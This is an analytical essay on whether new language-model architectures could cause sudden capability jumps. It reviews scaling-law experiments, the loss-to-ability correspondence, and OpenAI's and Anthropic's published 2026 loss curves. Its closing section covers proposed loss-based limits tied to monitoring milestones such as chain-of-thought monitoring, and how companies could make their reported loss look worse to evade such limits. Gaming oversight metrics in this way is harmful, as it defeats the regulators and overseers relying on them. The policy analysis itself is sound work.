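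These designs are already in very large models. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) lists hyper-connections among the innovations in its V4 models, released in April. Kimi (2026), the July announcement of the K3 model, attributes a combined gain of about 2.5 times over K2, released a year earlier, to Attention Residuals as well as a new attention mechanism, a sparser network, and better data and training recipes. The announcement doesn't define the measure. Taken at face value, the gain is slightly below the historical rate of Ho and colleagues, which works out at 2.8 times a year, so two new architectural components and a year of other work kept the company roughly on the trend.

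### Constant and growing gains

*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) derives from the Chinchilla form of the scaling law that if two designs share the same exponents, the gain is the same at every loss. A developer can then measure the gain once, on a small model. If the exponents differ, the gain measured on a small model will be wrong for a large run.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested two changes to the transformer whose gains grew with compute. The first normalises the running total at two points in the network and adds back the output of the early layers. Its gain rose from 1.12 at 10^18 operations to 1.25 at 10^20. The second deepens the network during training by copying its middle layers partway through and then training the copies separately. With both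 changes, the gain rose from 1.30 to 1.55 over the same range.

The team then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times as much compute as the largest run in its fits, and the loss was 0.03 nats lower than forecast. Based on the fitted curves, the compute gain over a standard transformer is 1.8 times at that scale and is projected to reach 2.7 times at 10^25 operations. The same model matched an estimated score for a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of downstream tests with about 19 times less compute, although the two had different training data. The gain therefore depends heavily on the baseline, since it was about 19 times against a model from 2020 but 1.8 times against a carefully tuned current one.

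The new design also needs its own tuning. When the team reused the standard transformer's settings for the first change, the improvement in the exponent disappeared. Comparisons can also depend on assumptions about irreducible loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, which compared two places to put the normalisation step, the same data implied that the older arrangement would eventually overtake the newer one if each had its own irreducible loss, but never would if they shared one. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for testing proposed architectures, partly addresses this by running every change at five compute budgets, but the largest is 10^20 operations.

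Even for established designs, it can be unclear whether the gain is constant or grows with scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, which saves compute. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grows with scale. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

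### What this means for sudden jumps

A constant 1.5x gain is unlikely to produce a jump. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, the field gains that much about every five months, and the trend consists largely of such improvements. A developer who adopts one gets a gain that competitors will probably match with a different improvement.

An architecture whose gain grows with scale can produce a surprise. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues project that the same design is worth 1.3 times the compute in a small test and 2.7 times in a full-size run. At the rate of algorithmic progress estimated by Ho and colleagues, those gains equal three months and nearly a year of progress. With a scaling exponent of 0.093, the cut in reducible loss grows from about 2 percent to 9 percent. The larger cut might carry a model across a nearby capability threshold, but it only brings forward progress that would have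 taken less than a year.

A small test might, however, miss a change as large as the transformer. The curves from Gundlach and colleagues, extended to smaller scales, cross at around 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would be the better design. Similarly, there may be an algorithm that looks worse than the transformer in every test researchers can now afford but would beat it at a larger scale.

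The date of discovery also affects the size of the jump. Had developers first tried transformers in 2023, the extrapolated gain would have been 352 instead of 77. Forethought argues more generally that a gain that grows with the budget is more valuable the later someone finds it, and also easier to notice, since even a clumsy version would then beat a well-tuned rival. The switch to a new design can be abrupt, but afterward the advantage grows only as fast as the budget does, so progress follows a steeper slope. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency rises by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

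It is hard to say how often to expect such a switch. Gundlach and colleagues found one architecture change on that scale between 2012 and 2023, and think future progress may again depend on rare transitions. One case is weak evidence for a rate, and Forethought argues that larger budgets may allow kinds of improvement that nobody could have found before. The few companies able to run experiments at that scale would find them first, and academic groups working at 10^20 operations could not check the gain.

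## Architecture swaps: does equal loss mean equal ability?

Premise 2 is that lower loss brings the same abilities however a developer achieves it. If an architecture lowers loss as much as ten times the compute would, it is worth ten times the compute only if this premise is true. On short tests, the premise looks roughly right for the designs that developers use today, as long as the training text stays the same. It fails for some designs that differ more from the transformer, and models with equal loss can also diverge after more training.

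### One curve for two architectures

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, ran the most direct test. They trained Mamba state-space models and transformers modelled on Meta's Llama 3, with up to about 420 million parameters. They trained each model on C4, FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) or a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. Adding public models of up to 20 billion parameters gave them more than 6,000 checkpoints. They measured each checkpoint's loss on general text and on the correct answers to nine downstream tests, including HellaSwag, MMLU and two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge.

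When the team plotted one loss against the other, the checkpoints of a given kind of model formed a curve. A change that only makes training more efficient moves a model further along its curve. A change in how much ability a model gets from a given pretraining loss puts it on a different curve. The team fitted each curve with a shifted power law:

L_test = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

L_text and L_test are the losses on general text and on the test, E_text and E_test are the lowest values that models trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line. If κ is less than 1, each further cut of the same size in pretraining loss lowers the test loss by more than the last. With K = 1 and κ = 0.5, for example, cutting the reducible text loss (L_text − E_text) from 0.36 to 0.25 lowers the reducible test loss by 0.1, and so does the much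 smaller cut from 0.04 to 0.01.

The training text had by far the largest effect on the curve. With losses in bits per byte, the area between the curves for two different training texts was 0.22, compared with 0.02 between a transformer and a Mamba model. Two transformers had the same average loss of 3.58 over five text collections, but on the right answers to MMLU questions, the one trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 2.24 and the one trained on C4 had 5.33. A transformer and a Mamba model both trained on the Pile text had the same average loss of 3.41 over the five collections, and their average test losses were also close, at 4.68 and 4.70.

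The match was looser for models trained on FineWeb-Edu. A transformer and a Mamba model both had a loss of 2.90 on that text, but on ARC-Easy the Mamba model's loss was 5.27 and the transformer's was 5.73. In a slightly smaller pair, the Mamba model's loss on ARC-Easy was lower by 0.36. Going from the smaller Mamba model to the larger one lowered the loss by 0.08 nats on FineWeb-Edu and 0.15 on ARC-Easy. The 0.46 gap between the two larger models on ARC-Easy was therefore about three times the improvement from using a larger Mamba model. Most recent architectural gains are smaller than 0.08 nats, so an architecture effect that is small compared with the effect of changing the data can still be large compared with the gain from a new design.

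Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention two possible exceptions. One is a set of public models that lay off the curve, perhaps because they use the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them. The other is a 2024 result by Saunshi and colleagues, who deepened a network during training by building on the layers of a smaller one and found that this changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues got part of their growing compute gain from a similar method, so loss may be a poor guide to ability in their case.

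### Smooth loss, accuracy at chance

A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the right answers fell smoothly along the fitted curve. The two architectures therefore share a relationship between losses, while the thresholds in premise 3 concern success on a task.

Models with equal loss can differ in accuracy because accuracy also depends on the probabilities they give the wrong options, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found. Suppose a transformer and a new design have the same pretraining loss and both give the right option a probability of 0.05, so their losses on that answer are also equal. If the transformer gives the best wrong option 0.06 and the new design gives it 0.04, only the new design answers correctly. The experiment is good evidence for premise 2 if ability is measured by a smooth loss, but it doesn't show that two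 architectures start to beat chance at the same point.

### The perplexity-capability correspondence

*Small-Scale Experiments* turns this result into a working principle, the perplexity-capability correspondence. It holds that models trained on the same data with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. Under this principle, a developer can choose between two architectures by loss alone, because the one that needs less compute to reach every loss also needs less compute to reach every ability.

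The researchers say that they assume the correspondence, and they recommend checking it each time. They checked it twice. When they compared two places to put the normalisation step, accuracy followed the same trend against loss in both designs. They also trained transformers of roughly 4 to 134 million parameters, with randomly chosen numbers of layers and attention heads. On any given test, transformers of different shapes had roughly the same relationship between loss and score, though this relationship varied greatly from one test to another, and on some tests a lower loss didn't always bring a higher score.

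Both checks compare transformers with other transformers. They could also miss a threshold, which would lie in tests where all the small models are still guessing. The researchers point out that a useful test must show some signal in small models, which rules out those tests.

### Equal loss and unequal scores

Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, found a mismatch when they compared ways to save memory during pretraining. Most of a network's parameters are in large matrices, and ordinary training stores and updates every entry. Low-rank methods save memory by approximating the matrices or their updates with much thinner ones. The team trained models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters on C4, using ordinary training and five low-rank methods, and tested them on eleven tasks without further training.

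Fira, which changes only the optimizer, reached the lowest loss at every size. CoLA changes the architecture, replacing each large matrix with two thin ones and a non-linear step between them. It still did better than Fira on several kinds of test at the two larger sizes, most clearly on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test. The table gives losses in nats, converted from the published perplexities.

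| Parameters | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, CoLA | ReCoRD score, ordinary training | ReCoRD score, CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.53 | 3.51 | 36.4 | 40.9 |
| 130 million | 3.22 | 3.25 | 44.0 | 49.6 |
| 350 million | 2.97 | 2.97 | 45.4 | 55.5 |

With ordinary training, the CoLA score rose by 9 points as the loss fell by 0.56 nats. At 350 million parameters, one model scored 10 points higher than the other on CoLA at the same loss, although their averages on the other ten tests differed by only 0.6 points.

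Shivagunde and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may account for part of the gap, though CoLA was ahead at all three sizes. They also found that loss alone predicted average test scores well, with a correlation of about 0.87 across 90 checkpoints. Adding eight measurements of the networks' internal structure raised the correlation to about 0.9. But those checkpoints came from different sizes and stages of training, so their losses varied widely. Loss can rank models well over a wide range and still fail to show which of two models with nearly equal loss is more capable, which is the comparison that matters when a developer swaps architectures.

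### What further training brings out

Some differences between models appear only after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the tasks developers want the model to do.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared the transformer with a range of other designs. The team pretrained more than 100 models on C4 and fine-tuned them on three sets of language tests. Five of the models reached almost the same pretraining loss.

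| Design | Parameters | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.7 billion | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Evolved Transformer (adds convolutions, which combine neighbouring tokens) | 1.0 billion | 1.62 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | 29.6 billion | 1.62 | 84.0 | 75.2 | 87.5 |
| Funnel Transformer (shortens the input from layer to layer) | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
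| MLP-Mixer (reads the input without attention) | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

The designs closest to the transformer kept nearly all of its ability, while the MLP-Mixer, which beat the transformer on the fixed-position bit puzzle, lost most of it. As the Mixer grew from 67 million to 2.9 billion parameters, its loss improved from 2.15 to 1.61 but its GLUE score fell from 65 to 57. Tay and colleagues suggest that SuperGLUE tasks generally require relating one part of the input to another, which convolutions do poorly. The Mixer may have failed for a similar reason, since its mixing weights don't depend on the content of the input.

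Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that, because their study covered Llama, GPT and Mamba models, other architectures are unlikely to behave differently. The 2022 results are evidence against such a broad claim, although those models used an older layout, with one network to read the input and another to write the output, and the 2022 team fine-tuned them before testing. Architectures also become widely used partly because their models do well on downstream tasks, so comparisons of popular architectures will tend to find similar ability at the same loss. That finding may not extend to new architectures, which haven't been selected in this way.

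Models with the same architecture and equal pretraining loss can also perform differently after fine-tuning. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in missing words until they nearly reached it. At that point the models made almost the same predictions, but larger models did better on downstream tasks, and downstream accuracy kept rising with more training after the loss had stopped falling. Adding a training objective designed to worsen downstream performance without raising the loss did worsen that performance.

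Since the predictions were the same, the difference had to lie in the networks' internal representations. Fine-tuning builds on those representations, so two models that make the same predictions can respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that the better models were in flatter regions, where small parameter changes barely raise the loss. They could reach the minimum loss only on simplified text, and they say that doing so on real data at scale currently takes too much compute.

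*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in more realistic models of up to 4 billion parameters. Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step, and its usual value is 0.1. The team pretrained models with different values and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, six of which required written reasoning. In one group of billion-parameter models with a long training run, the usual value gave the lowest loss, 2.609. Values of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but both models did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The larger increase in loss, about 0.1 nats, is greater than the reduction from most recent architectural changes.

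The best weight decay for reasoning was higher than the best for loss in four of the five groups. The two were the same in the fifth group, the 4-billion-parameter models, and Han and colleagues caution that lower loss may matter more than the ability to adapt for very large models or very long training runs. Mayilvahanan's team had found that weight decay made no difference to their curves, but they tried only 0.1 and a smaller value, and did no fine-tuning.

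### If the correspondence holds

If equal loss means equal ability, an architectural gain works like extra scale. A design with a compute-equivalent gain of two has the abilities of an older model trained with twice the compute, and it acquires each ability at the same loss. If transformers begin to answer exam questions at a loss of 2.2 on a certain text, the new design does too, but with half the training compute. A developer could predict a planned model's abilities from the test results of an older model with the same loss and training data, and a warning level based on transformers would remain valid for the new design.

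This would also let the developer check the correspondence between loss and ability with little compute before a large run, by training a smaller version of the new design to the loss of an existing model and comparing the two on every available test.

But the existing results extend only as far as the lowest loss that any older model has reached. Suppose that a company's best transformer has a loss of 1.50, and that a new design would reach 1.45 with the same budget. If equal loss means equal ability, the company can use its older models to predict what the new model will be able to do until its loss falls to 1.50. A transformer at 1.45 would also have the same abilities as the new model, but nobody has trained that transformer. Equal ability at equal loss therefore makes a jump easier to interpret afterwards, but it doesn't help predict the loss at which the next jump will occur.

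### If it fails

A new architecture could then bring an ability with little or no change in loss, as CoLA did on a small scale with reading comprehension. A company that tracked only loss would see nothing unusual in the new model, and a safety standard based on perplexity would put it in the same class as its predecessor. The difference would show up only in direct tests of the ability.

An architecture can also be less capable than its loss suggests. Among the models with a loss near 1.61 in the 2022 comparison, the transformer scored higher than every other architecture, and a standard based on loss would have overrated the Funnel Transformer and the Mixer. Overrating a model is less worrying for safety than underrating it. It also seems more likely for an arbitrary new design, but developers test many designs and keep those that do well on downstream tasks, which favours designs that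 are more capable than their loss suggests.

The correspondence between loss and ability across architectures can be close enough to rank models that are far apart in loss but too loose to predict the loss at which an ability appears. If two designs acquire an ability at losses 0.05 nats apart, that gap is as large as the entire improvement from a design that lowers loss as much as doubling the compute would.

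### Untested cases

The Mamba models that Mayilvahanan's team trained had about 420 million parameters, and the largest public ones they added had 2.8 billion. Leading models are far larger, and nobody has published a comparison of two architectures at that scale with the same data and the same loss.

All of these experiments used short tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Agents work through hundreds or thousands of steps, so small differences in the success rate per step compound. A design with a loss of 0.001 nats on each important step succeeds on a single step 99.9 percent of the time, and one with a loss of 0.002 nats succeeds 99.8 percent of the time. No ordinary benchmark would distinguish them, but on a task of 1,000 such steps, the first succeeds 37 percent of the time and the second 14 percent. Long tasks also require a model to use information from much earlier. Designs that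 compress the past into a running summary differ most there from designs that can look back at every token. Reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves could also widen the gap between two models of equal loss, as fine-tuning did.

This kind of test can't cover abilities that no existing model has. Researchers can compare the losses at which two architectures learn to answer exam questions because both have learned to do so. If neither has learned an ability, there are no losses to compare, and agreement on a hundred older abilities is only indirect evidence about the new one. Companies that adopt a new architecture also usually change their training data, which breaks the correspondence between loss and ability even where it would otherwise hold.

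## Loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

The closest evidence from the largest models is two loss curves, one that OpenAI published in November 2026 and one that Anthropic published two weeks later. OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster in 2026 than before, and Pachocki links particular levels of loss to new abilities. But broad measures of capability didn't rise faster when the loss began falling faster, and some large gains in capability came with almost no change in loss.

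### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's chart covers 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured them all on the same set of text from its own source code, which it had kept out of the training data. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German summary of Pachocki's post, lists the abilities he associates with each level.

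| Log-perplexity | Model | Linked ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | usable step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| below 0.8 | recent models | large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a newer model | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | none yet | further transformative abilities, not specified |

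overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the same figures. As perplexities they look unimpressive. GPT-3.5 was in effect choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time, and a model at 0.76 among 2.1. Over a long passage, though, the difference compounds. A model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token stretch of that code about three million times the probability that GPT-4 gave it.

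The most striking example is in mathematics. According to KIberblick, Pachocki recounts that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. Crossing a threshold would look like this from inside a company, but gradual progress could too, because an open problem counts only when it is completely solved, and people bring many more problems to a model once it has solved a few. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would have to give the same problems, with the same number of attempts, to models with losses of 0.80 and 0.85 that had gone through the same reinforcement learning.

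The GPT-4 entry suggests that a capability can also appear long after the loss has passed the threshold it requires. GPT-4 could reason in writing well enough for OpenAI to build on, but the first reasoning model, o1, arrived about a year and a half later with almost the same loss. If reinforcement learning works only on a base model below a certain loss, comparing o1 with its immediate predecessor would wrongly suggest that loss played no role in o1's reasoning ability.

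Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, and thinks that perhaps nobody tests for them today. That range is also narrow compared with OpenAI's recent steps. The Chinese news site 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 nats for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Another drop of 0.029 nats could start above 0.70 and end below 0.68.

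### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's points, with a bend in February 2026, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 on the second, 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's later range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

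The forecast depends heavily on which line the next models follow. If the second line continued, OpenAI would go from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. On the first line, it would take about 17 and 28 months.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the bend without any new kind of progress. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers went on finding ordinary improvements. It then fixed the problem and applied the stored-up improvements and its spare computing power all at once. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together, and the bend falls at about that time. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves room for a further large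 run, since outside estimates put such runs at three to four months. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but considers it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

The figures fit this account fairly well. On OpenAI's chart, Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The loss fell by 0.229 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 0.057 a year over roughly four years. If a company fell behind that pace and then caught up, its loss curve would have a long flat stretch followed by a steep drop. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog, so the 2027 models will be a test of this account.

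A backlog of small improvements can also produce a jump without any breakthrough. Two years of improvements, each too small to matter alone, would add up to one large step in loss if a company applied them all in a single training run.

Some of the bend may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on average, GPT-4o's loss per byte would be about 5 percent lower than its loss per token suggests, or roughly 0.04 on this chart. METR's first line falls by only about 0.07, so a correction of 0.04 would make the early years look much less flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

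Changes in the training text could also have lowered the loss. Raschka gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. OpenAI's test text is code, so training on more code would lower the loss on this chart even if the model learned little else. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

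Nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code either, as Pachocki concedes. If it is 0.3, the step from 0.761 to 0.732 removed 6 percent of the reducible loss. At the two scaling exponents used earlier for the ablation studies, that is equivalent to using 1.5 to 2 times the compute. If it is 0.6, the step removed 18 percent, equivalent to 3.6 to 8.5 times the compute. Those exponents come from other kinds of text, so the figures are only illustrative, but they range from an ordinary improvement to a very large one.

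### No matching bend in capability

METR expected the faster fall in loss to show up in broader measures. But in a research note of 5 December, reported by Techkoll, it found no break at the corresponding time in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index, the MCI.

The note proposes that models differ in how well they predict the next token and how well they use additional output tokens. A model that can write out a long chain of reasoning, notice an error and start again may beat a better predictor that cannot. Both indices let models write at any length, so they reward both abilities. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between the two. On this view, the index could rise in 2024 and 2025 while the loss barely moved, because the models were making better use of their output.

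METR presents this only as a possible explanation, in a format that it reviews less closely than its reports. The explanation also relies on a coincidence, because progress in using output tokens would have had to slow just as progress in prediction sped up, keeping the total on the same line. A more mundane possibility is that, as Lewis argues, the index doesn't have equal units, so its straight line means less than it appears to.

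Either way, a several-fold speedup in loss improvement had no visible effect on two broad measures of ability. This counts against the idea that faster progress in loss automatically brings a general jump in ability. It is weaker evidence about any single ability, because an index that combines many benchmarks smooths out a sudden gain on a few of them.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper by Henighan and colleagues, responded to OpenAI with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their levels, because each company measures loss on its own code. 机器之心 gives the losses together with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

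| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
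| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. This overstates the acceleration a little, because an unreleased model is dated earlier in its life than a released one. Techkoll reports that METR similarly judged that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks OpenAI's flat years before 2026 may explain part of the difference, which fits the backlog account.

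In August, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which had a loss of 0.248, and also had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238. If an ability appeared only once loss fell to 0.24, Anthropic's staff could have seen it that month, while the company's best public model still lacked it.

The November model scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on the AECI, a large gain for a fall in loss of 0.012. The gain reflects a steep trend rather than a sudden jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), another LessWrong post, uses a trend of 29 AECI points a year for Anthropic's recent models, and at that rate 6.9 points is just under three months of progress.

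### Nearly equal loss and very different scores

Several pairs of the two companies' models don't fit any simple link between loss and capability. 机器之心 gives the scores below for OpenAI's models. Anthropic tested those models with their public settings and its own models in their best internal configuration.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
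| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses differ by 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5, respectively.

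GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the most useful pair for estimating what pretraining alone contributes, because neither is a reasoning model. Between them, loss fell by 0.028 and the index score rose by 10 points. At the same ratio, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have raised the score by about 50 points, before counting any improvement in reinforcement learning. The actual gain was 27 points. The loss reductions of 2026 therefore came with fewer index points per unit of loss, perhaps because some of them came from better prediction of code in particular, or because points are harder to gain at the top of the scale.

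### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is the most discussed example of a Claude model above the trend on the capability index. dprkay redrew METR's chart of the AECI in several ways, one of which follows only Anthropic's largest model family at each date, first Opus and then Mythos. In that version, the index jumps substantially with Mythos and then rises 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay expects that some of the faster rise came from Anthropic's researchers using Mythos in their own work.

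The chart comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to dprkay, METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone but is consistent with a jump plus a change of slope. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about how to interpret what they had seen.

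In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist disputes that Mythos was the turning point, observing that each company's progress on the Epoch index sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's in late 2025, before Mythos Preview. Many people credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with AI development, but nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's, because agents were not good enough in 2024. A simpler explanation would be that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations and reached Anthropic later.

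Anthropic's losses allow a partial check on these accounts. The loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in Mythos Preview. If reinforcement learning had produced all the capability gains, the loss would have stayed flat, as it did for the three Sonnet models. Better pretraining can't have produced all the gains either, since Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. The fall to 0.250 averages 0.025 a year, only slightly faster than in earlier years, although an average over fourteen months could hide a single large drop.

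None of the three explanations involves a new architecture. Mythos was a larger model. If its size caused the jump, that would support premise 4, that one release can bring a large advance, but it would provide little evidence about premise 1.

### Architecture's share

Kaplan comes closest to an attribution when he says that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. 机器之心 also reports a disclosure from Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far less. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, but he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

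This means a company's best models could fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define a frontier model. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the threshold to 10^25.

The disclosure only partly settles the role of architecture. If compute per run grew little, something else lowered Anthropic's loss, and a better network design is one of several possible causes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate these causes at small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a representative open training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations each. Because the training texts differed, the losses weren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

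Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, or roughly 1.24 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, recipes account for about a third of the total gain. Architecture is only one part of a recipe, which also includes the optimizer, the starting values of the parameters and the learning-rate schedule. But these runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the 10^26 of a frontier model. A design whose advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does, would look much less important in these runs than in a frontier model.

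The published curves show modest falls in loss alongside large gains in ability, as the argument requires, but they don't show that architecture caused the falls. A company could settle much of this question by publishing the losses of an old design and a new one trained on the same data with the same budget. It has little reason to do so, because competitors would learn which design to copy.

### A common limit on loss

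Pachocki published OpenAI's curve to support a policy. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for AI companies to slow their progress together, which would require something to measure. Pachocki suggests "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a named milestone, and the companies would then move to the next limit. According to KIberblick, his example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which is the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

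His argument relies on the same suspicion as premise 3. Benchmarks stop being useful once models reach the top score, but loss has remained a useful measure for years, and it might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki thinks that AI research could produce a burst of results like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would be unlikely to keep up.

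Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool. But he has three objections to using loss as a limit, which 机器之心 describes in detail.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much this matters for models whose parameters anyone can download. Among open reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, the Epoch index rose 52 percent as fast as it did for the best open models overall (interval 35 to 75 percent), whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other pretraining data. By this estimate, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may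 not transfer to the leading companies, especially if a limit left them with no other way to improve.

Companies could also easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. These changes need not weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. In Han and colleagues' experiments with weight decay, settings that raised the loss by up to 0.1 nats produced models that reasoned better after fine-tuning. Making a model look weaker on a capability index is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie. Kaplan's examples also include training objectives other than next-token prediction, such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of writing it token by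 token. A new architecture of that sort could avoid a limit on loss altogether.

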